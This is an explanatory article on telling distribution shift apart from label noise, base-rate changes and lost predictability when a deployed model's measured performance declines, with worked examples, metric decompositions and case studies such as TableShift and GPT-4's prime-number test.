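# Telling distribution shift apart from noisier labels and less predictable outcomes when a model's performance falls over time

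## What a fall in measured performance can mean

Developers fit a predictive model to past cases whose outcomes they know, then use it to predict outcomes in new cases, such as which borrowers will default, which patients will be back in hospital within a month, or which card payments are fraudulent. As the new outcomes come in, the people who run the model can check its predictions and compute a score, such as accuracy (the share of predictions that were right). When they do this every month or every year, they quite often find that the score falls over time.

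A model's measured performance can fall over time because the world has changed and the model needs retraining. It can also fall because the later cases are harder to predict for any model, however recent its training data. The recorded outcomes may contain more mistakes, or the outcomes may depend more on things nobody measured. The score falls in much the same way whatever the reason, so a fall alone is not enough to conclude that the model needs retraining.

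*Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) includes an example in which models classify American high-school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013 as male or female. Around 1970, one model was about 99% accurate on portraits from its own training period and about 77% accurate on later ones. It kept about 90% of the accuracy of models retrained on the later portraits, so the retrained models were roughly 86% accurate (77 divided by 0.9). Retraining would therefore have recovered about nine of the 22 points lost, but not the other thirteen, at least for models of that kind. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) similarly warn in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, that the gap between a model's scores on old and new data combines the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty.

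### Changes in inputs, outcomes and labels

Let X stand for the information the model receives about a case and Y for the recorded outcome. Each period has a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome, and which splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

Distribution shift is any change in this joint distribution between periods. Input shift, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(X), which describes how often different inputs occur. For example, a lender starts to receive more applications from students. Conditional shift is a change in P(Y | X), the outcome distribution for given inputs. In the same example, students default more often than earlier students with the same income and credit history did. Researchers who work on data streams call a change in P(Y | X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) alone "virtual drift".

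Conditional shift includes more than changed behaviour. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists changes in measurement error and in unrecorded factors that affect the outcome among its causes. Suppose a hospital's staff become careless in coding diagnoses, so that one record in ten is now wrong. The patients and their illnesses are the same as before, but Y is the recorded diagnosis, and its distribution for a given kind of patient has changed. Label noise means errors like these in the outcomes used to score the model, so an increase in label noise is itself a distribution shift.

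It is more useful to ask how much of the loss a model fitted to the later period could recover than to ask "is it shift or is it noise?", which has no good answer if taken literally. "Genuine shift" here means the recoverable part of the loss. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) defines temporal shift in nearly the same way. It fits one model to the earlier period and one to the later, scores both on later data, and reports temporal shift only if the later model does better.

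The base rate is the share of cases in which the outcome occurs. Since it is the average of P(Y = 1 | X) over all the inputs, either kind of shift can move it, and the literature does not agree on where to file it. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) counts a changed base rate as virtual drift. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) notes that it can also change P(Y | X), which follows from Bayes' theorem:

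P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

If fraud becomes rarer but fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before, a given suspicious payment is less likely to be fraud than it was. Several common scores therefore change with the base rate even when the classifier has not changed.

### Best achievable error and excess error

Predictability is how well the best possible model could predict the outcome from the available inputs. For a yes-or-no outcome it has an exact measure. Let η(x) be the probability that the outcome occurs in a case with inputs x. The best any model can do is to predict "yes" where η(x) is above one half and "no" where it is below, and it will then be wrong with probability η(x) or 1 − η(x), whichever is smaller. Averaged over all cases, this gives the best achievable error, or Bayes error, which Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the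 optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, write as

Best = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))]

A model's excess error is its own error minus the best achievable error in the same period. With 1 for the earlier period and 2 for the later, the model's error is Err₁ = Best₁ + Excess₁ and then Err₂ = Best₂ + Excess₂. Subtracting one from the other gives

Err₂ − Err₁ = (Best₂ − Best₁) + (Excess₂ − Excess₁)

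The change in error is the change in best achievable error (Best) plus the change in excess error (Excess). This is true by definition, whatever has happened to the data. The change in Best includes the effects of label noise and lost predictability, and the change in Excess includes the effect of a model that no longer fits.

The distinction disappears if the inputs fully determine the label. In that case η(x) is always 0 or 1, so the best achievable error is zero in every period and all error is excess error. Much of the theory of distribution shift has made this assumption. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) criticises it for leaving out label noise and hidden factors, both common in practice, and instead lets the label vary at random for given inputs.

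Models are commonly retrained when their running error rises. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* that this practice is sound if the best achievable loss stays constant and the training method finds near-optimal models given enough data. If the best achievable loss changes, the running error can mislead. It rises with more noise even when the model is still optimal, and a drop in noise can hide the decline of a model that is no longer optimal. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of tabular datasets, describes loan default data where errors fell over time, although a model trained on the later period would have done better still. A drift detector that responds only to rising error would not raise an alarm in that case.

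Input shift can raise either term. Suppose 90% of cases are easy, meaning the more likely outcome has probability 0.9, and 10% are hard, meaning it has probability 0.6. The best possible model is right 87% of the time. If hard cases rise to half of the total, its accuracy falls to 75%. The outcome probabilities for each case are unchanged, and retraining would not help.

Hinder and colleagues construct an example of the other possibility. Each case has two numbers as inputs, and the label is positive when they have the same sign. In the first period the first number is always negative, so the label is positive exactly when the second number is negative, and a straight-line classifier can learn this perfectly. In the second period the first number is always positive. The rule that produces the labels has not changed, but the old classifier is now wrong on every case. A new straight-line classifier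 would be right on every case, so the best achievable error is still zero and the entire fall in performance is excess error. A more flexible model, such as a decision tree, could have learned the rule for both periods, but only from training data that covered both.

The best achievable error is hard to measure because nobody observes η(x) directly. One approach is to ask many people to label each case and treat the share of "yes" answers as η(x). Ushio and colleagues show how this can go wrong with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Its creators found the images by searching for class names and then shrank them. In a later project, people labelled the shrunken test images, with about fifty labels per image, and disagreed more. The best achievable error estimated from these later labels was higher than the error an existing image classifier had made on the original labels.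 No classifier can have an error below the true minimum, so the estimate applied to a different, noisier set of labels. A best achievable error always applies to particular inputs and a particular way of producing labels.

A practical substitute for the best achievable error is the error of a later-period reference model, which is the same kind of model as the deployed one but trained on later data. Both models are tested on the same later cases. Apart from sampling error, the reference model's error cannot be lower than the best achievable error, and it may be much higher. The difference between the two models' errors is therefore a cautious estimate of the deployed model's excess error.

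### Two worlds with the same accuracy

A small example shows how little we can learn from a score. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, A and B. In the first period, the outcome occurs with probability 0.9 for both kinds, and the model predicts "yes" for every case. It is right 90% of the time, and no model could do better.

In world N (for noise), both probabilities fall to 0.7. The model still predicts "yes" and its accuracy is 70%. No model can do better, because "yes" is still the better guess for both A and B. In world S (for shift), the probability rises to 1.0 for A and falls to 0.4 for B. The model is right on all the As and 40% of the Bs, so its accuracy is again 70%. A refitted model would predict "no" for B, which is right for 60% of the Bs, and its overall accuracy would be 80%.

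| | First period | World N | World S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome probability, A and B | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 1.0 and 0.4 |
| Error of the old model | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Best achievable error | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Excess error | 0 | 0 | 10% |

Error rises by 20 points in both worlds. In world N the whole rise is in best achievable error. In world S only half of it is, and refitting the model would remove the other ten points. Other routine checks would not separate the worlds either. The base rate falls from 90% to 70% in both, and A and B remain equally common, so monitoring only the inputs would detect no change. The worlds do differ in their error rates by kind, which are 30% for both A and B in world N, but zero for A and 60% for B in world S. An analyst would see this only after thinking to split the cases by kind.

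Two different changes could also have produced the data in World N. The outcome may have become less predictable, or it may still occur in 90% of cases while a quarter of the records, picked at random, now have the wrong label. In the second case, the recorded rate is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The recorded data are the same either way, so only evidence about how people produced the labels can distinguish the two explanations.

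### The same worlds under log loss

Accuracy depends only on which side of one half a prediction falls. Many models give a probability, and a common score for probabilities is log loss. If the forecast probability is p, the loss is −ln p when the outcome occurs and −ln(1 − p) when it does not, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. When the true probability is q, the average loss is

L(p, q) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

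This is smallest when p equals q, and the minimum, H(q) = L(q, q), is the entropy of the outcome. Any loss above the minimum is the penalty for a wrong forecast, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove the corresponding split for every proper loss, meaning one whose average is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. The minimum corresponds to the best achievable error, and the penalty corresponds to the excess error.

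If the model forecasts 0.9 for every case, its forecasts are correct in the first period and its log loss is H(0.9) = 0.325. In world N the true probability is 0.7, and the same forecasts have a log loss of 0.765, a rise of 0.439 (differences are calculated before rounding). The lowest achievable log loss has risen to H(0.7) = 0.611, which accounts for 0.286 of the rise. The remaining 0.154 is due to miscalibration, because the model still forecasts 90% when the outcome now occurs 70% of the time. Recalibration, which adjusts the forecasts without changing the underlying model, removes this part by changing every 0.9 to 0.7.

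So correcting the forecasts in world N would recover none of the lost accuracy, but it would remove about a third of the rise in log loss. Both results are right, and which one matters depends on how the forecasts are used. Correcting 0.9 to 0.7 doesn't help someone who acts only on "yes" or "no", but it helps an insurer who sets prices by the forecast a good deal.

The two measures differ even more in World S. Its log loss is also 0.765, but Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's decomposition divides the total differently. Besides miscalibration, the decomposition includes a "grouping" term, the loss from giving the same score to cases with different probabilities.

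| Part of the later log loss | World N | World S |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Grouping: A and B receive the same forecast | 0 | 0.274 |
| Best achievable log loss | 0.611 | 0.337 |
| Total | 0.765 | 0.765 |

Recalibration lowers log loss by 0.154 in both worlds, since it can only replace 0.9 with one other number. Lowering it by a further 0.274 in world S requires a model that can tell A from B. Although only half of the fall in accuracy in world S was recoverable, nearly all of the rise in log loss is recoverable (0.428 out of 0.439), because certainty about A almost makes up for the greater uncertainty about B.

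### Different causes, different repairs

Retraining can reduce excess error but not the floor, and recalibration removes only miscalibration. If careless labelling has raised the floor, the labels need repair. If the outcome has become less predictable from the present inputs, new inputs may help, because the floor depends on which inputs the model has. For example, deleting the column that records whether a case is A or B turns world S into world N, a single group with outcome probability 0.7 and no input to divide it by. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) makes the general point that redefining the task can change irreducible error, while changing the learning method cannot. The fall may also come from a fault in the data supply. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that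 a change in the population and a fault in the software that prepares the inputs can produce the same observed shift, though only the fault calls for a software repair.

*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) follows a classifier of questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, whose AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Purely random label errors would pull the AUC towards 0.5 but not below it, so a change in the relationship between inputs and labels is the more likely explanation. Quarterly retraining restored much of the performance, which fits that explanation.

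Retraining helped much less with the fraud detector in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026). The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were real fraud with the share of fraud caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. The best retrained model reached only 0.22 in the last period, so the original model's age leaves most of the fall unexplained. The retrained models may have been poor, or the later fraud may have been harder to spot. But the steepest part of the decline coincided with a drop in the fraud rate from 3.49% to 3.13%, and F1 tends to fall when fraud becomes rarer, even if the detector is still as good at telling fraud from honest payments.

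## Checking whether the metric moves with the base rate

A monitoring team can check first whether a change in the base rate explains the fall, because the check needs only the predictions and outcomes that it already has. The fraud detector whose F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 is a good place to start. Let π be the base rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual frauds that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest payments that it flags by mistake. Rearranging a formula from *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, gives

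F1 = 2·TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR·(1 − π)/π)

When the fraud rate drops from 3.49% to 3.13%, the number of honest payments per fraud rises from 27.7 to 30.9. If the TPR and FPR stay the same, this can lower an F1 score of 0.27 to no less than about 0.25. The drop in the fraud rate therefore explains at most about a third of the fall in F1.

### One detector at two base rates

In a pure base-rate change, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. Researchers call this label shift or prior shift.

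Suppose a detector either raises an alarm or doesn't, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05. In the first period, 10% of cases are positive. The detector gives each case a probability of being positive, 0.64 if it raises an alarm and 0.023 if it doesn't, and both are correct for that period. Then the base rate falls to 5%, while the detector stays the same.

| Metric | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5% |
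|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Accuracy | 93.50% | 94.25% |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.177 | 0.125 |
| R-squared | 0.46 | 0.27 |

Someone watching precision would think that the detector had got much worse, and someone watching log loss would think it had improved.

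The first three rows stay the same because they don't depend on how common each class is. The TPR uses only positive cases, the FPR uses only negative cases, and AUC compares pairs of one positive and one negative case, counting ties as half. AUC can still change if the spread of risk among the cases changes.

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, so it mixes the two classes:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

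Among 2,000 cases at the first base rate, the detector catches 160 of the 200 positives and raises 90 false alarms, so its precision is 160/250, or 0.64. At the second base rate, it catches 80 of the 100 positives and raises 95 false alarms, so its precision falls to 80/175, or 0.46. The detector still tells the classes apart as well as before, but the people who investigate its alarms now spend more than half of their time on false ones.

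Accuracy is π·TPR + (1 − π)·(1 − FPR). When only the base rate π changes, accuracy changes by the change in π multiplied by the difference between the model's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives. Here that is −0.05 × (0.80 − 0.95), a gain of 0.75 points. The gain is misleading because the accuracy of always predicting "no" rose from 90% in the first period to 95% in the second, moving from below the detector's accuracy to above it.

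The precision-recall curve plots precision against the TPR (recall) as the alarm threshold varies. The area under it depends on the base rate because precision does, and a model that guesses at random scores about π. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived formulas for this area and for AUC. AUC is one minus the average FPR, with the threshold set at the score of each positive case in turn. The precision-recall area is also one minus an average, but each FPR is first divided by the share of all cases above the threshold, and the average is multiplied by the share of negatives, both of which depend on the base rate.

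Researchers disagree about whether to report AUC or the area under the precision-recall curve. Siblini and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, explain that many applications with rare positives favour precision-based metrics because AUC gives false alarms too little weight. McDermott and colleagues argue that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the precision-recall area, and that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter most to the user. AUC is useful for diagnosing a fall over time because a pure base-rate change doesn't affect it. But it doesn't show how many of a fraud team's alarms will be false, so it makes sense to track both.

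### The Brier score and the skill score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. To see why it fell in the example, group the cases by forecast. For group k, let w be its share of all cases, p the forecast and o the share of cases in which the outcome occurred. Then

Brier = Σ w(p − o)² − Σ w(o − π)² + π(1 − π)

The first sum, called reliability, measures miscalibration. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups' observed rates differ from the overall base rate. It is subtracted, so a larger value is better. The last term, uncertainty, is the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. It depends only on π and is largest when π is one half.

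| Part of the Brier score | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (added) | 0 | 0.0031 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0.0417 | 0.0159 |
| Uncertainty (added) | 0.0900 | 0.0475 |
| Total | 0.0483 | 0.0347 |

Both parts that depend on the forecasts got worse, and the total improved only because the uncertainty term nearly halved. Log loss behaves the same way, with the entropy of the base rate in place of π(1 − π).

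The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the model with the forecaster who always states the base rate:

skill = 1 − Brier / (π(1 − π))

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the constant forecast scores 0. For a yes-or-no outcome, this score is the same as R-squared, the share of the outcome's variance that the forecasts explain. In the example, the score falls from 0.46 to 0.27. R-squared has a similar weakness when the outcome is a quantity such as a price. If a model's errors have a variance of 1 and the variance of prices drops from 4 to 2, R-squared falls from 0.75 to 0.5 although the errors are the same size.

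Part of the lost skill can be recovered without retraining. The old forecasts are too high for the new base rate, but Bayes' theorem corrects them by multiplying the odds of each forecast by the new odds of the outcome and dividing by the old odds. The forecast of 0.64 becomes 0.46, the forecast of 0.023 becomes 0.011, and the reliability term falls to zero. Skill is then 0.33, still well below the original 0.46. A skill score removes the advantage that a rarer outcome gives every forecaster, but it still depends on the base rate, so a fall in skill doesn't prove that the model has got worse at telling the classes apart.

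### Putting both periods on the same base rate

The simplest correction is to report the TPR and FPR separately for each period. If neither has moved more than chance would explain, the base rate accounts for any change in accuracy, precision or F1.

A team that wants to keep its usual metric can instead calculate what it would have been at a fixed base rate. Siblini and colleagues do this for precision. If π₀ is the reference base rate, they multiply the number of false alarms by

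π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

If the earlier base rate of 10% is the reference, the factor for the later period in the example is 0.474. The 95 false alarms then count as 45, so precision is 80/125, or 0.64 again. *Steering LLMs?* applies the same adjustment to F1.

Reweighting does the same for any metric that averages over cases. Each later positive gets a weight of 0.10/0.05, or 2, and each later negative gets a weight of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. With these weights and the detector's original forecasts, the later data reproduce every figure in the first column of the metrics table. Reweighting increases sampling error, however, because each of the few positives counts double.

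Siblini and colleagues, who work at the payments company Worldline, needed the correction because the precision-recall area of a fraud detector had fallen together with the fraud rate, and they could not tell whether the detector had also got worse. They tested the method on simulated data with a million points and two overlapping classes, lowering the base rate from 50% to 0.1%. The usual metrics fell steeply even though the model was the best possible one throughout, while the corrected metrics hardly moved. In a second simulation, they moved the classes closer together and varied the base rate at random. The corrected metrics declined smoothly, while the usual ones fluctuated. So a real loss of performance still shows up in the corrected metrics, but they can't identify its cause. In the second simulation, the model was again the best possible one, and performance fell because the classes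 had become harder to separate.

The reference rate also affects how much each kind of mistake counts. Siblini and colleagues compared how different metrics ranked 30 models on each of 614 datasets. On the four datasets with base rates below 1%, correcting a metric to a base rate of 50% made its rankings closer to AUC's than to the uncorrected metric's. They advise using a reference rate close to the real base rate. For monitoring, the earlier period's rate is the natural choice.

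### When inputs within a class change

These corrections can recover the earlier score only if P(X | Y) is the same in both periods, so that later positives look like earlier positives and later negatives look like earlier negatives. This is most plausible when the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms, and less plausible when the inputs help produce the outcome. For example, if a lender starts attracting safer applicants, the default rate falls, but the people who repay also look different from those who repaid before.

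The most direct test is to compare the inputs of earlier and later positives, and then do the same for negatives. With many inputs, an analyst can train a classifier to tell earlier positives from later ones. If the classifier does no better than chance on cases it was not trained on, this test gives no evidence of a change. A simpler test compares only the original model's scores within each class, or its TPR and FPR at several thresholds.

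A test that uses only the model's scores can explain why its metric moved but miss a change that would let a new model do better, as the two worlds from the previous section show. In both, the base rate falls from 90% to 70% and the model predicts "yes" for everyone, so the TPR and FPR are both 1 before and after. Reweighting to the old base rate brings accuracy back to 90% in both worlds, as if only the base rate had changed. That is true in world N, where kinds A and B each make up half of the positives and half of the negatives in both periods. In world S, kind A has also gone from 50% to 71% of the positives, and from 50% of the negatives to none of them. A refitted model could use this change to recover ten points of accuracy, but only a comparison of the inputs would reveal it.

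Small samples are a problem too, since positives are often rare. Suppose the TPR is 0.8 among 200 earlier positives and 0.7 among 100 later ones. The difference is less than two standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. With so few positives, a test that finds no change is only weak evidence that the TPR has stayed the same.

If the test finds a change, the model is not necessarily out of date. Suppose that in the first period of the example, clerks had wrongly recorded 5% of the true negatives as positives. The recorded base rate would have been 14.5% instead of 10%, and the detector's measured TPR would have been 0.57 instead of 0.80, because the detector would have correctly not flagged most of the extra "positives".

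### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In 2023, a test set with a base rate of 100% led to a well-known dispute about OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Because all 500 numbers were prime, accuracy on this test was the same as the true positive rate, and a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%.

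Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, the model's default answer had changed, but it had been poor at recognising primes all along.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised their test, adding 500 random composites between 1,000 and 20,000. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If its results on the primes were the same as before, the March version must have been right on about 70% of the composites and the June version on nearly all of them.

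Narayanan and Kapoor used harder composites, which may explain why their result for March seems to contradict this one. They used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About two-thirds of all composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5, which is close to the 70% that the March version apparently got right. Perhaps it recognised those and little else. The two teams tested different kinds of composites, so the error rate from one test did not apply to the other.

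Which version looks better also depends on the base rate. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. With that share of primes and the error rates implied by the revised test, the March version would be about 73% accurate and the June version about 89%. The June version would do better because always answering "composite" is usually correct when primes are rare.

The revised test does show a loss that the base rate can't explain. The June version called almost every number composite, so its answers no longer carried much information about whether a number was prime. But this result is for one prompt, and the June version had also stopped following that prompt's instruction to reason step by step. In a talk that October, after the revision, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still saw no evidence that the model had lost any capability, and said that slightly different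 prompts were needed to bring out its capabilities.

### TableShift and a controlled experiment

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) trained 19 types of model on the benchmark's 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. They compared the models' accuracy on new cases from familiar groups with their accuracy on an unfamiliar group, such as another region or type of school. This compares groups rather than periods, but the arithmetic is the same. The gap in accuracy was larger where the base rate differed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. They found no clear relationship between the gap and their measures of change in P(X) or P(Y | X).

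In four of the tasks, most of the models had exactly the accuracy of a rule that always predicts "no":

| Task | Base rate, familiar and new groups | Accuracy of always predicting "no" | Accuracy of most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood lead in children | 2.9%, 8.0% | 97.1%, 92.0% | 97.1%, 92.0% |
| Sepsis | 1.2%, 7.5% | 98.8%, 92.5% | 98.8%, 92.5% |
| Hospital deaths of intensive-care patients | 8.5%, 12.4% | 91.5%, 87.6% | 91.5%, 87.6% |
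| Home-equity loans | 25.5%, 56.9% | 74.5%, 43.1% | 74.5%, 43.1% |

The difference in base rates explains the whole gap for these models. At the threshold used, the models separated the classes no better in the familiar groups than in the new one.

In another task, predicting whether a pupil's next answer will be correct, the base rate fell from 69.5% to 43.7% and the accuracy of one of the best models fell from 94.3% to 58.4%. The change in base rate cannot explain most of the drop in accuracy. Even if all of the model's original errors had been on the class that became more common, its accuracy at the new base rate would still have been about 89%, so at least 31 points of the drop must come from changes within the classes.

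Gardner and colleagues warn that their measures can't establish what caused the gaps. The way they chose the tasks may also have strengthened the correlation. When there was no obvious way to divide the data, they picked the division that produced the largest accuracy gap, and a large difference in base rate is one of the easiest ways to get one.

In one controlled experiment, however, changing the base rate seems to have had little effect on accuracy. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, used artificial images of cats, dogs and wild animals from a generative model whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. When they changed the shares of the three classes from equal to 70%, 20% and 10%, a classifier's accuracy fell only from 97.67% to 97.38%. When they instead added heavy random noise to the images, accuracy fell by about 21 points on average, though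 the result varied widely between runs.

Khorasani and colleagues changed the class shares only in the training data and scored every classifier on the same balanced test set. Their experiment therefore measures the harm from training on the wrong class shares, whereas in TableShift the share of positives differed in the data used for scoring.

The classes were also much easier to separate. The best achievable error on the artificial images was 0.23%, so the image alone is nearly always enough to identify the class, and knowing the base rate adds little. Changing the class shares in the test set would also have had little effect on accuracy. The classifier trained on equal shares was wrong on 2.33% of the balanced test set, and even if all of those errors had been in the class that grew to 70%, its accuracy would have fallen by only about 2.6 points.

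The home-equity loans are at the other extreme. Most models got so little information from the inputs that they always predicted the answer that had been more common in training. In the new group that answer was right 43.1% of the time, and the opposite answer would have been right 56.9% of the time. The base rate accounts for those models' entire gap in accuracy, but anyone who knew the new base rate could have recovered nearly 14 points of it.

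## Checking whether the labels became noisier or changed meaning

If a change in the base rate does not explain the fall, the next step is to check the recorded outcomes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) describes researchers' common assumption that test labels are correct as a fallacy. A wrong label can make a correct prediction look like a mistake or a mistake look correct.

### How random label errors change accuracy

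Let a be the model's accuracy against the true outcomes. Suppose that each yes-or-no label is wrong with probability ρ, regardless of the case and of what the model predicted. A prediction matches the recorded label if both are right, which has probability a(1 − ρ), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)ρ. Adding the two gives

observed accuracy = a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ = a(1 − 2ρ) + ρ

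If a model's true accuracy is 90% and the flip rate ρ rises from 2% to 10%, its measured accuracy falls from 88.4% to 82.0%, although it predicts the true outcomes as well as before. Each one-point rise in ρ lowers its measured accuracy by 0.8 points. A perfect model would have a measured accuracy of 90% in the later period.

A team that knows the flip rate ρ can calculate the true accuracy a from the observed accuracy, using a = (observed − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ). An observed accuracy of 0.82 and a flip rate of 0.10 give (0.82 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.90. The same noise shrinks the measured gap between any two models to 1 − 2ρ times its true size. When ρ is 10%, a retrained model that is truly two points better will appear only 1.6 points better, but random flips don't change which model is ahead, apart from sampling error.

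With many classes, a wrong label seldom matches a wrong prediction, so the second term is close to zero and observed accuracy is about a(1 − ρ), which would be 81% in the example.

### Errors that depend on the class or on the model

Real labelling mistakes are rarely so even. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, distinguish two kinds. Noise is class-dependent if, say, annotators mistake wolves for huskies at a steady rate whatever the photograph. It is instance-dependent if some cases are more error-prone than others, as a blurry X-ray is. Let ρ₊ be the share of true positives that the records show as negative, and ρ₋ the share of true negatives that they show as positive. If the true probability of the outcome is η(x), the probability of a positive record is

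η_rec(x) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)·η(x) + ρ₋

When the two error rates are equal, η_rec(x) crosses one half exactly where η(x) does, so the best rule for predicting the records is also the best rule for predicting the truth. When they differ, η_rec(x) crosses one half at a different value of η(x). Suppose the records miss 30% of true positives and contain no other errors. A positive record is then more likely than a negative one only where η(x) is above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A model retrained on these records would learn to predict "no" for a case with a 60% chance of being positive. It would beat the deployed model on the later labels but be worse at predicting the true outcomes. So if one class has become noisier, a retrained model's better score does not prove that the old model is out of date.

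The formula also fails when label errors go together with the model's own errors. If ρ is the overall flip rate and ρ_w is the flip rate among cases that the model gets wrong, then

observed accuracy = a − ρ + 2(1 − a)ρ_w

With a true accuracy of 90% and a flip rate of 10%, measured accuracy is 82%, as before, if the label errors are independent of the model's errors. It is 80% if every wrong label falls on a case the model got right, and 100% if every wrong label falls on a case the model got wrong. Measured accuracy could come close to 100% if clerks see the model's prediction and copy it into the record.

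ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to test image classifiers, seems to have a milder form of the problem. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled its 50,000 validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. If those errors had been independent of the classifiers' errors, correcting them should have raised accuracy by around ten points. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2%, while multimodal language models gained 5–6%. The classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels had probably learned the original labellers' habits, including their mistakes. The new labels also accept several answers for a third of the images, so the gains do not come only from corrected errors.

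### Relabelling a sample from each period

The most direct way to measure label noise is to draw a random sample of cases from each period, shuffle them together and have the same people relabel them all without seeing the original label, the date or the model's prediction. The rate at which they disagree with the original labels is an estimate of the flip rate.

Wrong labels are heavily over-represented among a model's apparent mistakes, so re-examining only those cases to save money would overstate the label error rate. With 90% true accuracy and a 10% flip rate, 9% of all cases are right predictions with a wrong label, and another 9% are wrong predictions with a right label. Half of the apparent mistakes are therefore label errors, though only a tenth of all labels are wrong. Guo (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet in *Hard or Mislabeled?*. The label was wrong for 28% of the images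 that one standard classifier got "wrong" and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers got "wrong", compared with 11.1% of all images. An audit of apparent mistakes also misses every wrong label that agrees with the model.

Using the same people to audit both periods matters because auditors differ in their standards. Guo compared two human relabellings of ImageNet, which found that 11.1% and 15.7% of the original labels were wrong. They agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images. If one team had audited the earlier period and the other the later one, the difference between the teams could have looked like a 4.6-percentage-point rise in label noise.

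A single team's labeling standards can also change over time. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to mark every visible object, then only those that stand out at first sight, and they revised class definitions as the work went on. Shuffling examples from the two periods together before labeling them spreads such changes over both periods.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they are wrong with probability e, independently of the errors in the records, the disagreement rate is ρ + e − 2ρe. With e at 3%, flip rates ρ of 2% and 10% produce disagreement rates of 4.9% and 12.4%. Both are too high, but the measured rise of 7.5 points is close to the true rise of 8. But auditor error may be large on hard cases. Volkov and colleagues describe a set of difficult images on which the language model GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators. When the annotators reviewed these images,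 they accepted the model's answer about half the time.

Sampling error is often the tighter limit on how precisely an audit can measure a change in the flip rate. If the auditors relabel n cases from each period, the 95% margin on the change is about 1.96·√[(ρ₁(1 − ρ₁) + ρ₂(1 − ρ₂))/n], where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the flip rates in the two periods.

| Cases relabelled per period | Flip rate rises from 2% to 10% | Flip rate rises from 2% to 4% |
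|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 ± 6.5 points | 2 ± 4.7 points |
| 500 | 8 ± 2.9 points | 2 ± 2.1 points |
| 2,000 | 8 ± 1.5 points | 2 ± 1.1 points |

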